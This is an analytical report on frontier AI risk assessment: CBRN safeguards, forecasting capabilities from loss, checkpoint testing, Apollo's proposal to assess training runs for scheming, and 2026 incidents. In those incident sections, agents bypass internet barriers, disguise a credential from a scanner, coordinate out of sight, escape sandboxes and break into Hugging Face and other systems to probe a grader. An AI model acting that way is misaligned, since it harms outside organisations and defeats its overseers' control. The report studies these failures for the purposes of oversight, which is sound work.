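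Safeguards can also fail to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on contractors' use of its models from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the gap was less dangerous than the number of chats suggests. But it lasted eleven months, and no evaluation of the model or the filters would have found it. Anthropic disclosed the problem in its *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition of its regular assessment of the risks from all its models.

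Evidence from actual misuse is mildly reassuring. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes notable misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only case involving Fable or Mythos-class models was an attempt to copy a model by training another on its answers. However, Fable had been available to the public only since June, and the company can report only the misuse it detected.

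Time pressure can also affect the tests. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists "evaluation integrity under time pressure" among the topics of its conclusions for the release decision, alongside CBRN and cyber risks.

### Whether CBRN risk has stopped a release

It is unclear whether any company has refused outright to release a finished model because of CBRN risk. The best-known withheld model, Claude Mythos Preview, raised concerns mainly about cyberattacks. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed another unreleased model, Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web. But a company may keep a model in-house because it costs too much to run or because a better one is nearly ready, so the lack of release plans doesn't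 by itself show that Anthropic is withholding Model 2 for safety reasons.

The clearest effect of CBRN findings is the division between Fable and Mythos, which exists partly because of what the model could do in biology. Restricting Mythos costs Anthropic some sales and inconveniences some customers, but the company can still sell the same underlying model to the public as Fable. This is the kind of compromise we would expect from the incentive argument. We could test whether a company would give up most of the revenue only if a model's safeguards were clearly inadequate and no restricted version were worth selling.

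Anthropic came close to applying stricter requirements to Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that keeping the model at AI Safety Level 3 was "a non-trivial decision" and that Anthropic was prioritizing preparations for Level 4 on CBRN. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy, which puts less emphasis on determining whether a model has crossed specific thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, the online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card.

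An overall assessment can include evidence that a yes-or-no threshold leaves out, and the difficulty of judging Mythos 5 suggests that yes-or-no answers were becoming unreliable. But an overall assessment also makes it harder for outsiders to identify a result that should have stopped a release.

### What the reports leave out

Bowen and colleagues argued in March 2025 that companies should report tests both with and without safeguards, because neither result is enough alone. If a model has no dangerous abilities, it may be safe to release even if it rarely refuses harmful requests, though the company will need better safeguards for its next model. If a model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses such requests, the company might offer it through its own servers but should not publish the weights. If it has dangerous abilities and often complies, it needs stronger safeguards before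 any release. Readers can't tell which case applies if a company publishes only the refusal rate.

Google gave dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Few companies at the time reported results both with and without safeguards. Google said the model refused more often than its predecessors but gave no refusal rate. It also let customers train Gemini 1.5 further on any data they chose. Bowen and colleagues thought this made the safeguards trivial to remove.

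Meta publicly described its CBRN tests on Llama 3.1 in a single sentence and did not say which version it had tested. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for its V3 model. OpenAI's report on o1 was the most complete, with results for versions with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but did not specify how often they refused or report results with safeguards in place.

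Companies have since replaced all these models, and Anthropic's reporting has improved. The Mythos 5.1 system card identifies which version each section tested, gives exact scores next to the levels Anthropic considers notable, and includes the scales experts used. Anthropic also gives some outside evaluators versions with and without refusal training. But even the version without refusal training still refused or underperformed on a small share of sensitive biology tasks.

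Fuller reports make it easier to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR did this for a different risk, with access to unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion.

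For risks such as models acting on their own, Anthropic had given outside evaluators a near-final checkpoint. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 wanted similar scrutiny for biology and chemistry, where Anthropic had used outsiders to run exercises and grade results but had not disclosed any independent assessment of its unpublished CBRN evidence. They suggested that for every major release, an independent assessor should see all the data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion.

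Later that month, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that outside evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, had tested the new model before release. The reviewers had asked that outsiders also judge whether the CBRN evidence justified the company's conclusion.

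## Forecasting and testing a model part-way through training

A company's safety report describes a model that already exists. To learn about a dangerous ability early enough to change the training run, the company has to forecast what the finished model will be able to do or test a partly trained version.

### From computing power to prediction error

Most forecasts start with *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. If it gave the correct fragment a probability of 50%, its loss on that fragment is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and if it gave 90%, the loss is 0.11. The pretraining loss, also called *log-perplexity*, is the average over a large sample of text.

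A scaling law relates the loss to C, the amount of computation used in training:

loss = E + A ÷ C^α

E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers train a series of small models, find the values of E, A and α that best fit the results, and extend the curve to the size of the planned run. In an invented example, E is 0.50, α is 0.05 and the largest of the small models has a loss of 0.90. Each tenfold increase in computation then removes about 11% of the loss above E, so the forecast loss is 0.86 after one tenfold increase and 0.82 after two.

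Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki (2026), his counterpart at OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss is a good way to track progress because most other AI techniques mainly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text.

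A scaling law holds only while the training method stays much the same. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how far improvements in methods and data had shifted the scaling curve by training small models with each year's published methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training in 2025 could be 44 times as efficient as in 2019, and a forecast based on the 2019 curve would miss this gain. The runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of California's legal threshold for a frontier model, so the gains at the frontier may be quite different.

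### From general ability to a particular task

A company cannot tell from loss alone whether its next model could guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced *observational scaling laws*, which relate a model's general ability to its performance on particular tasks without any new training runs. They condensed the test results of each of about 100 public models into a few numbers that represent its general ability. Model families differed in how efficiently they turned computation into general ability, but the relationship between general ability and performance on other tasks was similar across families. They fitted an S-shaped curve to that relationship. A company could use the same method to plot its older models' virology scores against their general ability and estimate the score of a stronger model.

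Ruan and his colleagues found that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from smaller models. However, forecasts are much more sensitive to error in the steep middle of such a curve than near its flat bottom. If a company underestimates its next model's general ability by half a unit on the horizontal axis of a standard S-curve, the model might score 8% instead of the expected 5% near the bottom. In the middle, where the model is quickly becoming useful, it might score 62% instead of 50%, which makes the forecast error four times as large.

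Some impressive accuracy figures measure how well a formula fits existing models, which is easier than forecasting new ones. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted a formula to 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula used each model's pretraining loss and release date, and accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests. This means the typical error was a little under a third of the spread in scores. But Ivanov measured the formula's accuracy on the same 19 models. Fitting it to the older models and predicting the newer ones would be a stricter test, and the errors would probably be larger.

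Forecasts of progress over time have sometimes been badly wrong. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026) challenged the claim that this growth was exponential and fitted a curve that levels off instead. Growth has since sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the doubling time at about three and a half months. After one year at that pace, the time horizon would be 3.3 times as long as the seven-month trend predicts, and a forecast of levelling off would be too low by even more.

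Forecasts also depend on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares how well different trends predict results not used to fit them. Progress on three of four measures of capability sped up relative to a straight line from 2023, around the time developers began to use much more reinforcement learning and to train models that reason at length. Progress on the fourth, based on a set of programming problems called WeirdML, did not, so a forecaster who watched only that measure would have missed the change. WeirdML allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

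### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same unseen sample of its own code. METR published its analysis two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

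The table compares this break with the one in METR's time horizon.

| Measure | Earlier trend | Later trend | Error after one year for someone who expected the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falls 0.022 a year | Falls 0.156 a year | Loss is 0.134 lower than forecast |
| METR's time horizon | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 3.5 months | Time horizon is 3.3 times as long as forecast |

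An error of 0.134 is well over one and a half times the difference between the losses of GPT-3.5 (about 0.99) and GPT-4 (about 0.91) given in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have needed seven years to reduce the loss by as much as it would in one year at the later rate.

The trend over time failed to hold, but this doesn't show that scaling laws had stopped working. A scaling law predicts loss from the computation and methods used in a run, and outsiders knew neither. Steady growth in computation could not have caused the acceleration by itself. In the formula above, increasing computation tenfold every year would reduce the loss by slightly less each year, because the removable part shrinks. Something else must have changed, such as the pace of investment or the methods.

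gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied the accumulated improvements in quick succession on computing power it already had. If that is right, the company may have seen the break coming, and progress may slow once it has used up the backlog. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened.

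Part of the break may also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected this. Mowshowitz doubted it but noted that OpenAI's sample of unseen data was small and that the figures might not correct for a change in how models split text into fragments. Another criticism is that newer models train more heavily on code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov checked for this in open-weight models and found that measuring loss on other material, such as web pages, made little difference to the results.

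A faster fall in loss doesn't necessarily mean that every ability is improving faster. The capability indices ECI and MCI stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. To explain this gap, METR hypothesized in a research note of 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work on an answer. METR said it had reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

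For safety, the hardest step is predicting from a model's loss whether it will have a particular dangerous ability. OpenAI reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expected further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A safety team that knows a major advance is coming still has to find out whether the model will be better at proving theorems or at designing viruses.

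### Training in stages

A company can rely less on long-range forecasts by making each new model only moderately larger than the last. If it plans a run with ten times the computation of its previous one, it could first train and test a model with about 3.16 times as much, then take a second step of the same size (3.16 × 3.16 ≈ 10). If the company trains the intermediate model separately, the two runs together use about 32% more computation than the final run alone.

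| Number of steps | Increase at each step | Extra computation if the company trains each intermediate model separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 32% |
| 3 | 2.2 times | 68% |
| 4 | 1.8 times | 106% |

Splitting the increase into two steps would add about $320 million to the cost of the $1 billion run in the earlier example. That is expensive for a test, but the company also gets a finished model to sell or use. If the intermediate model is dangerous, the company can stop after spending $320 million rather than $1 billion. Splitting the increase into four steps more than doubles the cost, and each test covers only a small advance.

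Pausing a single run about a third of the way through avoids most of the extra cost. The company can later continue from the checkpoint, although it has to find another use for its chips during the tests. But a model a third of the way through a large run differs from a finished model trained with the same amount of computation. Developers usually make progressively smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, and this final phase noticeably improves the model. A checkpoint from the middle of a run hasn't been through that phase, so testers may underrate it. This is less of a problem with a separately trained model.

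*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposed a form of staged training. Whenever developers adopted better algorithms or data, they would first train with much less computation than the leading model used, then pause to measure both loss and practical abilities. If the small model did much better than expected, they would know that the full run might produce a sudden jump in abilities, and could stop.

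Less reassuringly, some improvements do little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. A company that relied on the small run would expect a 10% gain, but the large run would perform as if it had 3.6 times the computation in the forecast. Two 3.2-fold steps are much safer here than one small pilot followed by a huge run, because an algorithm's effect can change less between steps.

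Better algorithms also raise effective compute, so the step between two models can be larger than the increase in raw computation. METR's template calls for new tests when effective compute has grown fourfold. A 3.2-fold increase in raw computation stays below that threshold only if algorithmic efficiency improves by less than about 26% between the two models.

### How to test a checkpoint

To test a checkpoint, engineers copy the saved weights to separate machines so that the main run can continue. They can measure loss often and with little effort, but testing abilities takes more work. A pretraining checkpoint has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so testers usually show it several solved examples before each new question. To test whether it can act as an agent, they first need to give a copy at least some quick post-training.

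If training continues during the tests, the results describe an earlier version of the model. Suppose a run uses computation at a steady rate and a set of tests takes ten days. Testers who start with the checkpoint from day 40 finish on day 50, when the model has been trained with 25% more computation. For a checkpoint from day 10, the increase is 100%. The safety margin therefore has to cover both errors in the tests and everything the model may learn before the results arrive.

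Hillebrandt wanted developers to test increasingly often as the model approached the performance of the last frontier model. Tests at regular intervals already get closer together relative to the computation used so far. Ten more days of training doubles the total on day 10 but adds only a ninth on day 90. There is still a good case for testing more often late in training, because the model is then entering a range of ability that no previous model has reached, where earlier results give the least guidance.

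An unfinished model may understate the final one because practical abilities often lag behind loss. Consider a task with ten steps, all of which must go right:

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A modest improvement on each step of a task can turn a nearly useless model into a fairly reliable one. A test that counts only complete successes would give little warning of this at the first checkpoint, but one that gives credit for each correct step would show how close the model was. Hillebrandt likewise warned that coarse tests can miss an emerging ability or make its appearance look more sudden than it was.

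*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that companies define in advance the smaller abilities that make up a dangerous one, which it calls *precursory capabilities*. Standards bodies would agree on a common list of these, and companies would use it in place of today's loosely defined thresholds. Companies would also write safety cases at several milestones in a model's development and deployment. Anthropic already does something roughly similar when it tests for skills that are necessary but not sufficient for making a new weapon.

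The list would be especially useful for partly trained models, which may show some of the components before they can complete the whole task. It would also make companies easier to compare. But a model can have every component on a list and still fail to put them together, as novices did in the 2025 laboratory trial. It might also find a route to the same harm that needs other skills. A warning based on components is therefore a good reason to prepare safeguards or test more thoroughly, but a weaker reason to end the training run.

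### How post-training changes the result

Even a perfect test at the end of pretraining would miss much of what the released model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model, o3. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, but o3's capability score was 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

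In OpenAI's data, loss also changed little over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz concluded that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A safety team that looked only at loss during those years would have had almost no reason to repeat its tests, even though the models had become much more capable.

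Ivanov estimated this effect for open-weight models. Among models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the annual progress (95% range: 35% to 75%) would therefore have occurred without any improvement in loss. Ivanov was not sure that the figure applies to leading companies' private models, or that it would hold if developers put all their effort into post-training.

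Developers could also manipulate the loss figure if much depended on it. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to fragments of text that contain Z, yet it could be highly capable. Loss is safest when the company uses it as a warning alongside tests of real tasks.

A company that wants an early warning therefore has to test during post-training too. It could save a checkpoint after each major stage of reinforcement learning and test each one on the same agent tasks. It could also get a rough preview by applying a shortened version of the previous model's post-training to an early pretraining checkpoint. That preview would miss the effects of any new post-training method developed later in the run, and o3 came from such a method.

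### A proposal for outside training-run assessments

Checkpoint tests can also show how a model's behaviour changed during training. In 2026, Apollo Research proposed that outsiders regularly carry out *training-run assessments*, which examine a model's checkpoints, training data and training decisions as well as the final model. The proposal focused on post-training and on one risk, *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them.

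Testing the final model is usually enough if testers can easily bring out the behaviour that worries them. For example, if an early checkpoint used offensive language and the final model does not, the early problem no longer matters. Scheming is different because a model that is good at scheming will behave well when it thinks someone is watching. According to Apollo Research, such a model can escape detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and testers can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict its behaviour in other situations.

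The proposal assumes that a model will scheme clumsily before it learns to scheme well. During reinforcement learning, a model with an unintended goal might discover that it scores better by pretending to share its developers' aims. At first it would probably have to work this out in its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, where testers could read it. It might also misbehave openly before it had learned which actions its developers would notice.

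Further training could then remove the evidence without removing the goal. Developers penalise obvious bad behaviour, which could teach the model to be more careful. They also often reward shorter reasoning, so the model may stop writing out a strategy it has used many times. Training the model to be polite and harmless may make its reasoning sound more innocent. If developers notice alarming reasoning, they may train the model on examples with nicer wording. After enough rounds of this, the written reasoning may no longer be a reliable warning.

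Some evidence supports parts of this account. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that, as training goes on, models reason more about how a program will grade their work. In one set of tests by Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than GPT-5.5 did. This may be because the possibility had become too obvious to mention, or because GPT-5.6 noticed it less often. Neither the companies' reports nor Apollo's results show that a model was concealing hidden goals.

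The proposal's author thought it more likely than not that scheming, if it arose, would be detectable at some point during post-training and much harder to detect at the end. Both claims have to be true, so if they were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 71% for the pair to reach 50%. A model might learn to hide its goals before anyone tested it, and then testing checkpoints would not help. Or researchers might learn to detect scheming directly from a model's internal computations, so that testing the final model would be enough. An assessment could still be worthwhile at much lower odds, because missing a powerful scheming model would do so much harm.

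### What the assessors would examine

Apollo Research divides the work into checkpoint tests, data inspections and process reviews.

| Part of the assessment | What outsiders examine | What it could reveal | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | The behaviour and written reasoning of models saved during post-training | A tendency that appears and later disappears from view | A competitor could train its own model on large amounts of the reasoning |
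| Data inspections | Example answers, practice tasks, grading programs and the model's recorded attempts | Whether training rewarded deception, and where it began | Much of the material consists of valuable trade secrets |
| Process reviews | A record of what developers noticed during the run and how they responded | Whether repeated fixes removed the cause of a problem or only its visible signs | Nobody knows how much of this is safe |

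In the simplest checkpoint test, an evaluator sends the company a fixed set of tests, and the company runs them and returns the transcripts. Direct access to the checkpoints is more useful because the evaluator can follow up on odd results and the company has less influence over which transcripts the evaluator sees. Apollo Research thinks companies should start trials of the simpler version immediately.

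Checkpoint tests cannot show whether the company rewarded a behaviour during training. Suppose a checkpoint reasons deceptively in 1% of an evaluator's tests. If it never does so on its training tasks, training may not be strengthening the habit. If it reasons deceptively on those tasks and scores well, the company is teaching it to deceive. To tell these cases apart, outsiders need to see the model's recorded attempts at its training tasks and their scores.

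Inspecting the data could also help find the cause of a failure. A company can remove one faulty set of examples fairly easily, but a pressure that runs through hundreds of practice tasks is harder to correct. Staff at AI companies told the proposal's author that they could usually trace failures to specific flaws in the data. The author worried that company teams have strong incentives to reach this conclusion and wanted someone independent to check it.

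A process review covers choices that the data alone would not explain. Suppose a model learns to cheat on a badly designed programming task. Developers could fix the task and restart from a checkpoint saved before the cheating began. Or they could keep the current model and add examples of honest work, which may teach it not to cheat or merely to cheat less visibly. Each decision may be reasonable, but after dozens of them the developers have in effect selected a model for its ability to pass their own checks. Apollo Research considers these reviews easier to arrange than data inspections because a company could share an edited log.

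### Trade secrets, delay and independence

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. A company can protect information that is valuable only in bulk, such as millions of training examples, by having evaluators work on the company's computers and limiting how much they can take away. These measures don't protect an idea for a better training method, which may be short enough for an evaluator to remember. Confidentiality agreements help, but the company still has to trust the evaluator. The proposal therefore suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

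The methods are also immature. Researchers have not yet found a clear case of a model that schemes coherently in ordinary use, so they can't check whether a test would detect one. Evaluators need deep access to develop better methods, but companies have little reason to grant it until the methods are proven. Small joint projects could help solve this problem, although an evaluator that studies only the parts of a training run a company selects should not vouch for the whole run.

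An assessment during training need not delay a release, because evaluators can examine checkpoints while training continues. Apollo Research would separate early assessments from the release schedule altogether, because they would mainly be useful for developing the methods.

That arrangement makes it easier for companies to agree, but it weakens the assessment's effect on any one release. If the evaluators finish two months after launch, a bad result can lead only to withdrawing the model or changing the next one. Even an assessment that ends on time would delay the release if it found a serious problem and the company acted on it, because the saving covers only the time spent looking for problems.

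Company staff know their training runs far better than any outsider, and they already monitor them. But they do this mainly to fix faults that would harm the product, and a model that hides its goals may still work very well as a product. Apollo Research expects independent evaluators to add credibility and to examine risks that companies have less reason to investigate. Apollo has a stake in this, since it intends to carry out such assessments itself.

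The same methods could help detect deliberate tampering. A company or employee might train a model to secretly serve someone's interests, or to hide an ability unless the user enters a particular phrase. Testers of the final model would have to guess the phrase, but an inspector might find it in the training data. Part of the proposal is already common practice for biological and chemical weapons, where companies test versions that have no refusal training and that they never intend to release.

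### Assessments of models in internal use

METR has carried out broader assessments not tied to any single release. In May 2026 it published its Frontier Risk Report, with cooperation from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes it as the first systematic study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them. One METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic for the project.

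METR examined the risk of a *rogue deployment*, in which AI agents run on a company's computers without its knowledge or permission. It concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. The motive it had in mind was the fairly mundane one of getting extra computing power to complete a task. METR did not think the models could hide such a deployment from a serious investigation, because they still made poor judgements in long, complicated projects. They therefore could not cause major damage this way for now.

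That conclusion depends partly on each company's security, which a test of the model alone wouldn't measure. The reassuring part may not hold for long, because it depends on a weakness that companies are working hard to remove. METR planned to repeat the exercise later in the year. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI's pretraining loss falls in six months by about as much as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a large change could still happen between twice-yearly assessments.

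In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought, based on unpublished examples, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

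Both assessments come later than a checkpoint test, because the company is already using the models. The October review shows why forecasts of ability matter. If the company believes a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, it needs to know how soon a stronger one will arrive.

### Forecasting behaviour shortly before release

OpenAI has tried a different kind of forecast for models that are nearly ready. In June 2026 it described *deployment simulation*, a method for estimating how often a new model will behave badly after release. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details, has the new model respond in place of the old one, and counts the unwanted responses. For coding agents, it simulates the tools so that the model's actions can't affect live systems.

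AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* reports that OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from releases in the GPT-5 series, and also tried the method on 120,000 records of coding agents working inside the company. The predictions had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If OpenAI predicted a behaviour in 10 per 100,000 conversations, a typical error would mean the actual rate was 15 or about 7. The method revealed at least one unwanted behaviour before release, and models were less likely to recognise that they were being tested.

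This level of accuracy is useful for common problems, and OpenAI could measure it by comparing its predictions with what happened soon after release. The method is much weaker for rare events. If a behaviour occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of 1.3 million has only about a 12% chance of including an example. Past conversations may also be a poor guide to what people will ask of a model with new abilities, especially people who want to misuse it.

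Deployment simulation also comes too late to give the warning expected from a checkpoint test, because it needs a candidate model that behaves much like the final one. By then, the company has paid for nearly all of the training. Companies could test their forecasts earlier in the run as well. At each checkpoint, they could record the scores they expect from the finished model, then publish how far off they were once training ends. Outsiders could then see how accurate the forecasts were when most of the training budget was still unspent.

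## Incidents and pauses before public release in 2026

METR warned in early 2025 that an unreleased model could harm people outside the company that built it. This happened several times in the summer of 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies paused some of their training.

### Failures that appeared only in internal use

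In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), OpenAI described the earliest case it reported, which did little damage. It had paused its staff's access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but during limited, monitored use by staff, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured.

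Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one exercise, its task was to speed up the training of a small language model and post the results only to the company's internal chat. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed those instructions instead, and spent an hour finding a way around the barrier meant to keep it off the internet. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner and openly said that was why.

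OpenAI thinks tests designed for shorter tasks can miss such behaviour, because each step may look acceptable while the whole sequence does not. It therefore built a monitor that reviews everything the model has done in a session and can pause the work. It also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out, so the low rating was partly due to luck.

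A small set of replays can't rule out serious misses. If the monitor caught every serious case in 30 replays, it could still be missing almost one in ten such cases overall. OpenAI nevertheless restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards.

Because of the pause, OpenAI lost some use of the model and had to rebuild its safeguards. The company quickly closed the GitHub submission, but it could not fully undo the leak because other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The spread of a technique for speeding up training was harmless, but the spread of a working cyberattack would not have been.

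### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, a day after that report, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, as evaluators often do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that the company never intended to release.

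The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then left their test environment and took part in the attack.

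The agents attacked Hugging Face to get higher test scores. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve, so they looked for a way to cheat. They could already produce the right answers, but they thought the automatic grader would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

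Broken test questions contributed a great deal to the incident. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual account activity on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had begun to coordinate. By then the agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. No safety evaluation caught the attack. OpenAI stopped the test, locked away the research model's weights and delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning.

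OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data. But it acknowledged dozens of other incidents as it investigated further, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). Agents had affected government websites in the US and Australia and leaked private images from ChatGPT users. By late October, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

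The break-in directly supports the argument that models can cause harm before release. Even a perfect pre-deployment test would not have prevented it, because OpenAI would have had no occasion to run one on a model it was keeping in-house.

But the case is also a problem for anyone who wants more tests during training, because the harm came from a dangerous-capability evaluation. A partly trained model may not have finished its safety training, and evaluators may switch off whatever safeguards it has. Testing such models every few weeks creates more opportunities for an escape. Companies therefore need secure test environments before they start testing frequently, at least for cyber abilities. A multiple-choice test on virology doesn't carry the same risk, since the model needs no tools to take it.

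For METR's investigation, three people spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to the conclusions had been removed. METR also admitted being somewhat aware, while drafting, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but it stood by its findings.

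### Warning signs during training

The research model had shown signs of the same behaviour two months earlier, while OpenAI was training new research models. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents on an internal system, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and some of the internet access in late May.

In early July the agents' activity overloaded the internal system and took it down. Security staff fixed the weakness they knew about, rebuilt the system and let the cybersecurity tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The alert that exposed the agents came 68 days after the first note.

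After the break-in, OpenAI searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model. Elaborate attempts to cheat and serious cases of unauthorised communication had both become more common as the run went on. Training had also reinforced some of the cheating by giving it high scores.

Apollo Research's proposed training-run assessments would look for this kind of evidence, which existed in this case. An outsider looking in June might still have missed it, because OpenAI adjusted its search tools to recognise behaviour it had learned about from the incident. The observations in late May had already given OpenAI a warning that did not depend on hindsight, but the people who had seen it and the people who decided to continue testing did not put their information together. A rule that such findings must go to whoever can stop the run might have solved that problem, but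 a better test of the checkpoint would not have.

This part of the story depends on OpenAI's own account. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the company's response.

### The case for limited, monitored use

Drawing on its experience with the long-running model, OpenAI argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never quite match real use. In its view, a company should therefore start with a small number of users, watch the model closely, and be ready to pause or withdraw it. The company can then turn each failure into a new test before giving more people access.

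Anthropic's experience supports the claim that tests miss rare failures. The company reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity test runs and found three escapes, or about one in 47,000, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. At that rate, a set of 1,000 test runs would have about a 2% chance of including an escape. The rate in other settings could be very different, because these escapes happened where someone had set up the test network incorrectly.

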